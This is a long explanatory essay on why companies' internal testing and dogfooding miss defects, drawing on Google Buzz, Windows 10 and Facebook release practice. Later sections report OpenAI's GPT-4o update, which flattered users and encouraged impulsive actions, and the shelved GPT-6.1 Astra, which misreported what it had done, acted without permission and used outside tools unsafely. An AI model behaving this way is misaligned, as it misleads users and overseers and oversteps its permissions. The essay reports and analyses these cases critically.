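On 9 February 2010 Google added a social network called Buzz to Gmail, its email service. People could post updates, links, photos and videos for their followers. To save new users from finding their friends one by one, Buzz automatically set them up to follow the people they emailed and chatted with most, as its product manager, Todd Jackson, explained in *Millions of Buzz users, and improvements based on your feedback* (2010).

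Buzz prompted users to create a public profile the first time they posted or commented. By default, the profile displayed the people they followed and the people who followed them, but only those who also had public profiles. A notice disclosed the lists, and users could hide them with a checkbox. Users told Google that the checkbox was too hard to find, and anyone who missed it published a list of the people they wrote to most.

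Several users noticed the privacy problem within a day, according to Boulton (2010), in *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says*. Google had tested Buzz with its more than 20,000 employees but not with its Trusted Tester programme, a network of employees' friends and relatives who try products before launch. Bradley Horowitz, the vice president responsible for Buzz, said Google had not anticipated the anger. Jackson said the discomfort of so many people showed that testing among employees had not been enough, according to GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010).

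Google made its first changes on 11 February, when it made the option to hide the lists more prominent, showed users which of their followers would appear in public, and let them block any follower. Two days later, in *A new Buzz start-up experience based on your feedback* (2010), Jackson apologised and announced that Buzz would only suggest people to follow. It would also stop automatically connecting users' public photo albums and the articles they shared through Google Reader, and users would be able to switch Buzz off in Gmail's settings. Google did not ask existing users to review their choices until 5 April, in *Confirm your Buzz settings* (2010).

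Other people could still follow a Google Buzz user without asking, so the user had to keep watching for unwanted followers and blocking them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, made this objection in its *In re Google Buzz*, which describes its complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, filed a week after the launch.

### Why the lists looked harmless inside Google

If employees tried Buzz on their work accounts, the people they wrote to most were other employees. Colleagues could learn little from a list of these contacts that wasn't already in the staff directory. Everyone on the list also worked for the same company and could get into trouble for misusing what they saw.

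EPIC pointed out that outside Google, the same kind of list could reveal a lover, a doctor or a lawyer. One blogger's third most frequent contact was her abusive ex-husband. An article from the Women's Media Center quotes her and says Google had assumed that all contacts were friendly. Political activists were in danger from strangers. Evgeny Morozov, who studies how authoritarian governments use the internet, wrote that if he worked for the Iranian or Chinese government, he would immediately have activists' Buzz accounts searched for connections it didn't know about. *Google Buzzkill*, a post from CITP, a Princeton University research centre, quotes him and adds that even a few hours of exposure can do irreversible harm.

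Whether a Google Buzz contact list caused trouble could depend on the user's position. Andrew McLaughlin had run Google's public policy work before moving to the White House. eWeek's *Ex-Googler Falls Prey to Wonderful Privacy Flaw of Google Buzz* reported that his Buzz profile listed almost 30 Google employees, including senior lobbyists and lawyers. They would have been ordinary colleagues while he worked at Google, but once he worked for the government, a political website used the list to ask whether he was making policy with his old employer through private email.

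Lauren Weinstein, a privacy campaigner, offered a related explanation in NNSquad's *The Google Buzz Launch*. He wrote that people inside Google shared information so freely that they may not have seen how carefully other people keep parts of their lives separate. He had no inside information and called this speculation.

Both explanations are plausible, but Google has not published what its employees reported. It had more than 20,000 of them, so some probably had an ex-partner they feared, though they might not have wanted to explain that to their employer. Someone may also have raised the problem and been overruled. Readers who commented on the CITP post suspected that Google knew people would object and went ahead to get users quickly. The post itself said the Buzz team had probably never consulted Google's full-time privacy and free-expression staff. If someone did object, the defect was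 noticed before release, and a more varied group of testers might not have prevented the failure.

### What the Federal Trade Commission alleged

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Google on 30 March 2011. By then, Google had received thousands of complaints from people whose contacts had been exposed. In some cases, those contacts included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors.

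At the launch, Gmail users had to choose between "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". The FTC alleged that clicking "Nah" did not keep people out of Buzz. According to the FTC's business blog, Buzz members could still follow someone who had clicked it, and if that person already had a Google profile, they could appear on those members' public profiles. People who clicked "Nah" also saw a link to Buzz in Gmail, and clicking the link enrolled them without warning. "Turn Off Buzz" did not fully remove people either.

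An employee could have discovered this by clicking "Nah" and then looking at a colleague's profile, without knowing anything about dissidents or abusers. But people who have agreed to try a new product are unlikely to start by declining it, so probably few employees tried this during the trial.

The FTC also alleged that Google broke its privacy policy when it used Gmail contacts to build a social network. In the policy, Google had promised to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose. Everyday use would not reveal this kind of violation, because finding it requires comparing the design with the policy.

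The settlement barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than it had promised. Google also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and pay for independent audits every two years for 20 years. The FTC notes that its complaint is not a finding that Google broke the law, nor is the settlement an admission. When Google announced in October 2011 that it would close Buzz, its newer social network, Google+, had more than 40 million users (Boulton, 2011, *Google Closing Buzz, Jaiku in Latest House Cleaning*).

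### Knowing how the product is meant to work

Employees who have sat through months of meetings about a product know what it is for and where to click first, so they can't easily tell whether the opening screen would make sense to someone who has never heard of it.

Google Wave, a communication tool launched before Buzz, is the usual example. A *Newsweek* writer quoted in the CITP post thought that its engineers had talked themselves into believing they had invented something better than email, while outsiders found it bafflingly hard to use. The research firm Forrester blamed the marketing. According to its *Buzz as a PM failure*, people could not tell whether Wave was meant to replace or supplement email, or whether it was for everyone or only technical people. A clear explanation at launch might have helped even if the program was confusing, so Wave is only weak evidence that employees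 had stopped noticing its difficulties.

Employees with old accounts may also never again see the first steps a new user takes in a product. Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, measured something similar with software instead of people. They ran a program that automatically explores Meta's apps, using both brand-new accounts and accounts that already had friends, posts and messages. With the new accounts, the program reached 1,127 "endpoints", which are mostly app screens, across five apps. With the established accounts, it reached far more endpoints overall but missed 101 (9%) of those it had reached with the new accounts.

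Some of the 101 were screens that introduce the app to new users. Others were settings pages deep in the menus, which the program was more likely to open when an empty account had little else to tap. Testing with established accounts missed no crashes as a result. Over ten builds, it found all 260 crashes that testing with new accounts found, and 300 more. But an introduction can work without errors and still leave a new customer with no idea what to do, which a crash count doesn't measure.

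### Having to stay

Customers who dislike a product can often leave, and its maker can learn from their departure. For *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (2024), Tkalich, Klotins and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on 13 software products at companies with offices in Norway. When customers cancelled their subscriptions to an online sports coaching service, the team behind it asked them why. Another team used telemetry to decide which features to drop.

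When employees have to use a product, neither their usage data nor their complaints reliably show whether customers would keep it. Suppose 1,000 employees and 1,000 customers start using a new calendar that is slower than its rivals. After six months, 600 of the customers have gone back to another calendar, but all 1,000 employees still open the new one every morning because the firm schedules its meetings there. The firm's internal telemetry would make the calendar look popular. Employees may complain, but the firm can't tell from their complaints whether the calendar is bad enough for customers to stop paying for it.

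Compulsory use by employees still helps to find crashes, but it isn't evidence of demand. No published cases seem to show clearly that a firm mistook it for demand, since products fail for many reasons at once.

### Workarounds and silence

Employees can work around problems in ways that customers can't. They can ask the person who wrote the feature, or learn from a colleague that a file has to be saved twice. A new recruit may pick up the trick in the first week and take it for the normal way to use the program. The defect is then well known inside the firm, but nobody thinks to report it.

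People who do recognise a defect may assume that somebody else has reported it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people notice a defect. Each gains b if anyone reports it, and whoever reports it pays a cost c, smaller than b, in time and trouble. Let s be the probability that any one person stays silent. In the balanced case, where nobody can do better by changing their behaviour, reporting and staying silent are worth the same:

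b − c = b × (1 − s^(n−1))

This gives s^(n−1) = c/b, so the chance that all n people stay silent is:

s^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the effort of reporting a defect is a fifth of the benefit each person would get from the report, a defect that two people notice goes unreported 4% of the time. The figure rises to 17% with ten people and approaches 20% with more, because each extra witness gives the others more reason to leave the reporting to someone else.

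Real employees don't calculate like this, and some like filing bug reports. The model is still a useful warning that a defect everyone complains about at lunch may not be in the bug database. Good examples are hard to find because an unreported defect leaves no record until a customer complains.

### Attackers and missing groups

Few employees try to harm one another through the company's products, because they use their real names and could be fired for harassing a colleague. An internal trial therefore does little to test the features that protect people from each other.

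Buzz had a defect of this kind. Until the changes of 11 February, users could block a follower only if that follower had created a public profile, so a stalker could avoid being blocked by not creating one. An employee would have found this out only by trying to block somebody, and few people have reason to block a colleague.

Dogfooding leaves out young children because firms don't employ them, although children use many of their products. Within two weeks of Buzz's launch, the *Los Angeles Times* reported an analyst's warning that it posed a major privacy risk for children. Some employees are in acute distress that might lead them to confide in an AI chatbot, but they keep it away from work.

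Unlike the crashes on cheap phones discussed earlier, an accessibility defect can affect every member of a group. For example, a blind person may use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on the screen. If a programmer gives the "Send" button a picture but no text label, the screen reader may just say "button". Sighted employees could press the button every day without noticing the fault. It affects everyone who relies on a screen reader, so a trial needs only one such person to find it, and adding 49 more may help little. Finding a crash that affects 1 in 1,000 cheap phones, by contrast, takes thousands of those phones.

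### When employees make good customers

Tkalich and colleagues found that seven of the 13 software teams they studied used their own products, and these teams mostly described doing so as an easy, quick and cheap way to get feedback. They didn't have to recruit people for tests, and the practice worked best when the person who found a fault could also repair it. A technical lead at an online bank described developers using its app, spotting a bug and deciding to fix it the next day.

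Three of the seven teams stressed the importance of experience in the product's field. One made a calculation tool for construction engineers. Its product manager had worked as an engineer on similar projects and so already had an idea of what the tool should do. The other two teams made the sports coaching service and an app for people with symptoms of irritable bowel syndrome.

The six teams that didn't report using their own products included those making maritime surveillance for coast guards, rehabilitation support for patients, and a case-processing system for public servants. People outside those groups would struggle to use such products for their real purpose. But a team that made an emissions tracker for ship operators did count itself among its users.

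The study is good evidence of what developers find useful, but little evidence of how many defects they catch. The researchers did not count defects, and they found the companies they studied through existing research projects and contacts. Developers who use their own product are also badly placed to judge what they have missed.

Employees most clearly resemble customers when the product is a tool for programmers. People who work on a code editor spend the day writing, searching and correcting code, as its customers do. When the editor takes ten seconds to find a file, they are as annoyed as any customer and, like customers, can compare it with other editors they have used. This is one reason Cutler's order to build Windows NT on NT made sense for finding faults in a system that programmers would use.

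Even the developers of a code editor differ from some of its customers. They know its shortcuts and mostly open their own company's code, written in the languages the company prefers. A customer may have a much older program in another language, and no colleague who can explain an error message. Dogfooding is a good test of whether experienced programmers can get work done with the editor, but not of whether beginners can learn it.

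### Bringing in outsiders

A trusted tester programme adds people outside the firm who will keep its secrets. Google's programme would have brought in employees' friends and relatives who did other kinds of work and so had patients, pupils or clients among their contacts.

Outside testers might not have exposed the problem. Jackson wrote that tens of millions of people tried Buzz in its first two days, and the FTC counted complaints in the thousands. If 5,000 out of 20 million people complained, that was one in 4,000. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 outsiders would have had only a 22% chance of producing even one complaint. The true chance was probably much higher, because most unhappy customers never write to the company, while testers know that it wants their opinion. But a small group of friendly outsiders could still have missed the problem.

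Tkalich and colleagues warn that parents and friends may also praise a product to please its developer. Six of the teams they studied tried out their products on people they knew. One developer showed new features of a travel app to his 14-year-old daughter to get a rough idea of whether they made sense. Asking a relative is sensible as long as the team treats the response as only a first check.

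Outside volunteers can mislead a firm too. At the online bank, most beta users liked a new layout, but many of the main customers were unhappy when they got it. The team persuaded management to keep the layout because it was better for business, and satisfaction later recovered. The beta users' opinions didn't match the main customers' first reaction, but they may have been a better guide to what customers would think once they got used to the change.

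In a usability study, a researcher watches outsiders try to complete a task, often while they think aloud. This is the most direct way to avoid the effects of insider knowledge, because the participants have none. A product manager at the maritime surveillance company told Tkalich and colleagues that such sessions showed what users misunderstood, which click data alone did not. But the sessions take time to arrange, and a designer at the travel app thought recruiting people for many advanced tests was a poor use of resources.

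Usability studies are usually short, and participants often work with an invented account. A participant trying Buzz with invented contacts could have found the checkbox confusing, but would not have seen an ex-husband's name appear. An unnamed source told a reporter that Google had brought outsiders into its usability lab to try Buzz. If so, either nobody there saw the danger or Google did not act on what the participants said.

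A firm can also look for possible harms before users run into them. The FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) says the settlement required Google to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to people's information and check whether its safeguards were good enough. Outside critics thought of abusers and authoritarian governments within days of the launch, so a specialist who asked who might misuse the lists would probably have thought of them beforehand. This approach depends on somebody asking the right question, but it doesn't require anyone at risk to take part in a trial.

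### Acting as another person

Meta's employees can test new features as someone other than themselves. In November 2022 the company launched the Test Universe, a simulated version of its social networks that contains only artificial accounts. These accounts post, comment and message each other every day, and each has a "persona" that sets how often it uses each feature. They run on the same systems as real accounts but have no contact with them. An employee can claim an account, log in as its owner and try a new feature without touching anybody's private data. By August 2023 there were more than 80,000 artificial accounts, and about 21,000 employees had used one.

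Using the simulation is more like testing than dogfooding, since nobody in it has real friends to talk to. Alshahwan and colleagues measured how popular the simulation was, but not how many defects employees found in it. Their best results come from automatic testing with separate groups of artificial accounts, where accounts with a history exposed more than twice as many crashes as empty ones. This is strong evidence that realistic accounts help automatic testing find crashes, but it doesn't show whether they help employees understand other people.

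Acting as someone else works well for finding out what a program does, because the answer doesn't depend on who does the checking. With two accounts, an engineer could have joined Buzz on one and used the other to open the profile as a stranger and read the list of contacts. With a third, the engineer could have clicked "Nah" and checked whether that account appeared anywhere.

The engineer still has to think of playing a stranger, and some of Meta's choices make that less likely. When an employee claims an account, the system automatically makes it friends with the accounts that the employee's teammates have claimed. This gives the account a natural network, but the same sort of network made Buzz look harmless. Employees also grew tired of random artificial posts, so Meta let them choose topics that interested them. More employees then used the simulation, but the posts they saw were closer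 to their own tastes.

It is even harder for employees to pretend not to know the product, or to have a need they don't have. An engineer who knows where a setting is can't really struggle to find it. A sighted employee who turns on a screen reader and switches off the display will quickly discover that the "Send" button is unlabelled. But the same employee may also struggle with a page that an experienced blind user would get through in seconds, and so report a problem that hardly exists. They may also miss a broken shortcut that the blind user relies on every day.

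## From noticing a defect to stopping a release

A defect that somebody has noticed can still reach customers. That person has to file a report. Someone else then has to match it with other reports of the same problem, judge how serious the defect is and find a developer to repair it. If the repair isn't ready in time, a manager has to choose between releasing the product with the defect and missing the release date.

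### Whose reports become tasks

Facebook's employees and customers both reported problems in its phone apps by choosing "Report a Problem" from a menu or shaking the phone, and all the reports went into one database. According to Rossi and colleagues, software automatically turned every report from an employee into a task on the developers' to-do list. It did this with customers' reports only when enough people had reported the same issue, because many customers sent in trivial complaints, feature requests or junk.

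Under the rule for employees, a developer looks at a rare defect after a single report. The developer can also ask the colleague who reported it what happened, which is much harder with a stranger. But developers also have to read every employee's pet complaints, and they may stop reading carefully if too many reports are worthless. Rossi and colleagues raise the same concern about automated tests, whose results developers learn to ignore after enough false alarms.

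Facebook's rule also gave extra weight to employees' phones and habits. Rossi and colleagues mention no exception for outside alpha and beta testers, so the threshold presumably applied to them too. A defect in the Android app, which fewer employees used, would therefore often have needed more people to report it than one in the iPhone app before a developer heard about it. Crashes were less affected because the app reported them automatically.

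A threshold on the number of reports filters out junk with little effort, and it works well for common defects in a product with a billion users but badly for rare ones. Suppose 100,000 outsiders test a program and the firm looks at any issue with at least ten reports. A misplaced icon annoys 1 tester in 100, and 2% of those testers report it, so the firm can expect 20 reports. Another defect deletes the files of 1 tester in 10,000, and half of those testers report it, so the firm can expect five. If people report independently, the misplaced icon has a better than 99% chance of reaching the threshold, while the defect that deletes files has a 3% chance.

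Ranking the two defects by harm reverses the order. If the icon wastes a minute for each of 1,000 testers, they lose about 17 hours in total. If the ten people who lost files each spend 20 hours recreating them, they lose 200 hours.

Lowering the threshold to five reports would raise the lost-files defect's chance of reaching it to 56%, but only if the software groups all the reports as one defect. One affected user might write that the Documents folder is empty, another that photos have disappeared, and a third that online storage has stopped working. If the software treats these as three separate issues and each report is equally likely to fall under any of them, the chance that at least one issue reaches five reports is only 8%.

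### The Windows update that deleted files

In October 2018 Microsoft paused an update to Windows 10 two days into its release because some people who installed it had lost files. The company explained the cause in *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018).

Windows lets people move standard folders such as Documents and Pictures, for example to a second drive when the first is full. Microsoft calls this Known Folder Redirection. Windows then uses the new folder, but files already in the old one stay there unless someone moves them. After an update in April 2018, some people with redirected folders complained about extra, empty copies of those folders. Microsoft therefore added code to the October update to remove the empty copies. Combined with another change in how the update was built, this code deleted the old folders even when they still had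 files in them.

People could lose files in three situations:

- They had redirected a folder to another drive and left files in the old one.
- They had redirected a folder to another location, such as one in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, and had not accepted Windows' offer to move the files.
- They had switched on automatic saving in an early version of the OneDrive program, which redirected the folder without moving what was already there.

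People in the last group may not have known that they had two folders.

Microsoft put reports of actual data loss at 0.01% of installations. At that rate, 100 million installations would lead to 10,000 people reporting lost data. The estimate is rough because only people who had clicked "check for updates" could get the update at that point, and they may have organised their files differently from other users. It also leaves out anyone who had not yet noticed that an old folder was gone.

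According to TechTarget, some volunteer testers, known as Windows Insiders, reported missing files before the release, but Microsoft did not act because it received too few complaints. bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims* describes the reports as months old and seemingly ignored. PC Gamer's *Microsoft thinks it fixed the file deletion bug in the October update* differs slightly, saying that Microsoft knew about the problem in an earlier test build and thought it had fixed it.

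A better way of ranking reports would have helped if nobody had read them, but not if Microsoft had read them and the repair had failed. Microsoft's post does not mention the earlier warnings, but it announces that Insiders can now rate the impact and severity of a problem when they report it, so that Microsoft can follow the worst issues "even when feedback volume is low". This remedy would be an odd choice if the number of reports had played no part, so TechTarget's explanation is probably at least partly right.

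The case therefore supports the view that rare, severe defects are overlooked when defects are judged by the number of reports. Microsoft wrote new code in response to complaints about empty folders, which did users little harm, but released the update despite reports of lost files. The strength of this evidence is harder to judge without knowing how many Insiders reported each problem.

Microsoft also didn't say in its post whether any employees lost files. Builds normally went to tens of thousands of employees before they reached Insiders. If 30,000 employees had installed the update and lost files at the rate customers reported, Microsoft could have expected three cases, with a 95% chance of at least one. But three cases among 30,000 people are easy to blame on user error, and there might have been none if the employees' folders were all set up in the same standard way.

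A severity rating lets one person's report stand out, but the person giving it sees only the result of a defect, not its cause. Someone who has lost years of photographs may choose the highest rating, and so may someone who hates a new menu. Some people who report missing files have forgotten where they saved them. Still, reading a few dozen mistaken reports of lost data seems worthwhile to find one real case. Microsoft does not seem to have published a count of the rare defects the new ratings helped it catch.

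### Repairing, removing or delaying

At Facebook, a team of fewer than ten release engineers decided which defects were launch-blocking. Senior developers took turns joining the team, for one release every two months or so. Rossi and colleagues call the decision subjective and report that the team thought it had become stricter over the years. The rotation may have helped, because developers saw the trouble that a late change caused for the people releasing it.

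Issues labeled launch-blocking at Facebook never blocked a release, according to a footnote in the paper. Developers fixed them in time, or release engineers reverted the affected part to an earlier version. Reverting is often the safest response to a defect in a new component, such as a photo viewer, and it let the company avoid both shipping a known defect and delaying the whole release.

The date still affected quality. Developers submitted more changes on the day the release engineers copied the master code, and releases with a larger share of these last-minute changes needed more fixes afterwards. Facebook reduced the rush by moving that day from Thursday to Sunday, and Rossi and colleagues say that quality improved.

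Frequent releases make it easier to hold back a change. Over four years, Facebook shortened the Android app's release cycle from eight weeks to one, so a developer whose change missed a release had to wait only a week for the next. Rossi and colleagues suggest that this is why Android developers rushed less than iPhone developers, who had to wait two weeks. The shorter cycle did not appear to increase the crash rate or the number of launch-blocking issues per day of the cycle. But Facebook was also improving its automated tests during those years, which could have hidden some harm from releasing more often.

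### The GPT-4o update

An AI company is less able to remove one faulty part. OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into a single updated model. If the combination behaves badly, the company can give the model extra instructions or return to the previous version, but it can't remove one change from the finished model the way Facebook could remove a photo viewer.

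In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains how the update passed the company's checks.

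In part of its training process, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself. The company's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

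OpenAI's evaluations before the release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. Users with the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

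OpenAI's expert testers spent a good deal of time talking to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said this one felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these doubts but released it because users had reacted well.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said that releasing the model was "the wrong call".

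The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, which the test also used, along with direct comparisons and usage patterns. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery could be expected to do well. The test also measured people's immediate reactions, while some of the harm from bad encouragement comes later.

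Still, a tester's sense that an update is "slightly off" is weak evidence. Whether it should stop a release depends on how often testers feel the same way about good updates. The table gives an invented example of 100 updates, ten of them bad. Testers feel uneasy about eight of the ten bad updates and 27 of the 90 good ones.

| Testers' reaction | Bad updates | Good updates |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy | 8 | 27 |
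| Not uneasy | 2 | 63 |

These testers are fairly perceptive, yet 27 of the 35 updates that worry them are fine. Suppose an A/B test passes 90% of good updates and half of bad ones, whatever the testers thought. Of the updates that worry testers but pass the A/B test, about 24 are good and four are bad. Releasing one of them makes sense if a bad release would do less than about six times the harm of holding back a good update.

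If users enjoy the fault, as they may with flattery, the A/B test could also pass 90% of bad updates. About seven bad updates would then pass, and the ratio would fall from six to a little over three. A bad update could do lasting harm even if OpenAI can reverse it in a day. Hundreds of millions of people used the product, some for very personal advice, and the company can't undo a decision that someone made because the model encouraged it.

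The testers were examining the model, so this was internal testing rather than dogfooding. OpenAI mentions in neither account what employees noticed when they used the new model for their own work. An employee who asks for help with a spreadsheet may see little flattery anyway, because the task gives the model few opportunities for it.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to the evaluations it uses for release decisions and to give hands-on testing more weight. It planned an optional alpha phase for some updates to let interested users comment before release. It also said problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Until then, the evaluations that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests of deception mainly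 to track overall progress.

There is good evidence that the process changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes an evaluation of alignment (how well a model does what people want) that can stop a model before employees start using it. OpenAI's longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. It includes one test in coding and another in which a search tool is broken.

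It is less clear whether these changes made flattery rarer. To show that they did, OpenAI would need to run the same sycophancy test on models it released before and after April 2025, and check that users notice the difference. Its descriptions of its newer tests focus on deception and unauthorised actions, which have become more pressing now that models carry out long tasks on their own. A model could improve on both and still flatter users.

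### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did poorly on alignment tests.

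Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful in an agent, except when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction.

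In one respect, this decision was the opposite of the one on GPT-4o. OpenAI had promised in 2025 that deception could block a launch, and in 2026 deception helped to block one. But the company did not have to choose between uneasy staff and good test results, because the results supported the researchers' concerns. We therefore can't infer from this decision what OpenAI would do if a model passed every test and a few experienced people still thought something was wrong with it.

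It is also weak evidence for dogfooding. The reported grounds are alignment tests that compared the model with its predecessor on particular kinds of behaviour. Employees may have been using GPT-6.1 Astra at work, and some may have noticed it overstepping, but the news reports don't mention this. Jain did say that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

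Other circumstances made it easier to stop. Zeff describes a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue throughout the industry, and Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI was also releasing models quickly, and it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Like a Facebook developer with another release a week away, OpenAI lost less by stopping than it would have if its next model had been a year off. Seven weeks is still a significant delay in such a competitive industry, and Zeff says it is rare for a major AI developer to drop a release over safety.

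### The warnings that nobody publishes

We know about the testers' warnings in the Windows and GPT-4o cases only because the releases went wrong, so these cases may exaggerate how much firms should listen to their testers. In the invented example of 100 updates, testers worried about eight of the ten that failed and 27 of the good ones, so fewer than a quarter of their worries were justified. But nobody would write an article about the 27 good updates, and a reader who saw only the ten failures might conclude that a worried tester is nearly always right.

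OpenAI could answer part of this for GPT-4o, because it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch. It has not said how many testers disliked the April update, or how often testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out well. A tester who says that every new model feels a bit off gives very little warning about a bad one. After a failure, people also tend to remember their doubts as firmer than they were.

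Decisions to stop a release are hard to judge for a different reason. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers can't find out how much damage it would have done. It might have caused a serious incident, or users might have found it slightly annoying and much more useful than its predecessor. When a firm mistakenly holds back a good product, it loses sales and users lose the benefit, but there is no failure for anyone to investigate.

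Successful repairs are just as hard to see. Facebook's developers dealt with launch-blocking issues so routinely that none blocked a release, and customers never heard about most of them. Rossi and colleagues published how many there were per day, but not what they were or who found them. Facebook reviewed each critical issue that reached customers to find the cause and prevent similar ones. That is sensible, but it means the company studied its failures more closely than the defects it caught in time.

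A firm could get a fairer record by asking testers before each release how likely it is to go badly, and keeping every answer regardless of the outcome. After 50 releases, it could check whether the updates that testers rated at 30% had gone wrong about three times in ten. The firm couldn't check the predictions for releases it cancelled, but it would know before the next argument about a launch whether "slightly off" from a particular tester should outweigh a good A/B test.

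## What AI companies learn from using their own models

The feedback employees can give an AI company about a model depends on how much they use it and what they use it for. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed figures on such use in 2026.

### Who uses the models, and how much

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who keeps three agents busy all day adds three. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The figure measures time rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach counts as much as one that spends eight hours fixing an important bug.

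OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of its models a day, at the prices outside developers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" includes managers and people who build research infrastructure. In January they used agents mainly to write code. By August they used them more for every kind of research work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but still very little for high-level planning.

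OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the company's programming agent, Codex, had become the main AI tool in every department, including legal and recruiting. More than a quarter of what business staff did with it was engineering or coding, so even employees who aren't programmers use it partly as programmers do.

Anthropic's staff also rely heavily on agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), they counted only sessions that employees had started themselves, added up the hours of agents working in parallel, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one. This ratio can't be compared directly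 with the one for OpenAI's researchers, because the two companies count differently and OpenAI's figure leaves out some tools.

None of these figures separates unreleased models from those that customers already had, but *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a 5 September post about a model that wasn't yet generally available. In it, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, called GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" and said his team's productivity had risen so much that it moved some plans forward by six months. OpenAI was running experiments with Astra-class models by late July, so some staff had access at least several weeks before the public did. In an August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that outperformed Claude Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026).

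Neither company seems to have published how many employees had each unreleased model, for how many days, or for which tasks.

### How the public's use differs

Most people use AI for things other than programming. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues analysed about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. About a quarter were for writing, about a tenth for tutoring or teaching, and 4.2% for programming. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, which is still tens of millions of messages a day. The study leaves out business accounts and predates most of the growth in agents, so programming may well have a larger share now.

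Claude's public users are more like its makers. In January 2026 Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks in its sample of Claude conversations, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations, and use was concentrated in coding. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, resemble its makers even more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In 56% of the sessions, people were mainly writing, fixing or testing code, or directing other agents. Another 17% were for running software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for analysis or prose.

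Even customers with the same tasks as the staff may have less skill. A model rated each user's expertise in the task from the session transcript. Novices' sessions reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, and everyone else 5–7%. A company that looked only at its experts' sessions would therefore expect novices to give up about a third as often as they do. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the gap, since a session that goes badly can make its user look less expert.

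Anthropic's workforce is also becoming less like these novices. According to Park, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff.

Employees can also spend far more on usage than most customers would pay. At $600 a day, a month of 22 working days comes to about $13,000. Someone with that budget can run several agents on the same problem, let the model think without a time limit, and never learn how the product behaves near a usage limit.

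### The case for relying on self-interest

Companies that depend on their own models are the first to suffer from the models' faults. An optimist would conclude that they need little outside pressure to find and fix those faults. Several features of their work make this conclusion more plausible for them than for an ordinary software firm.

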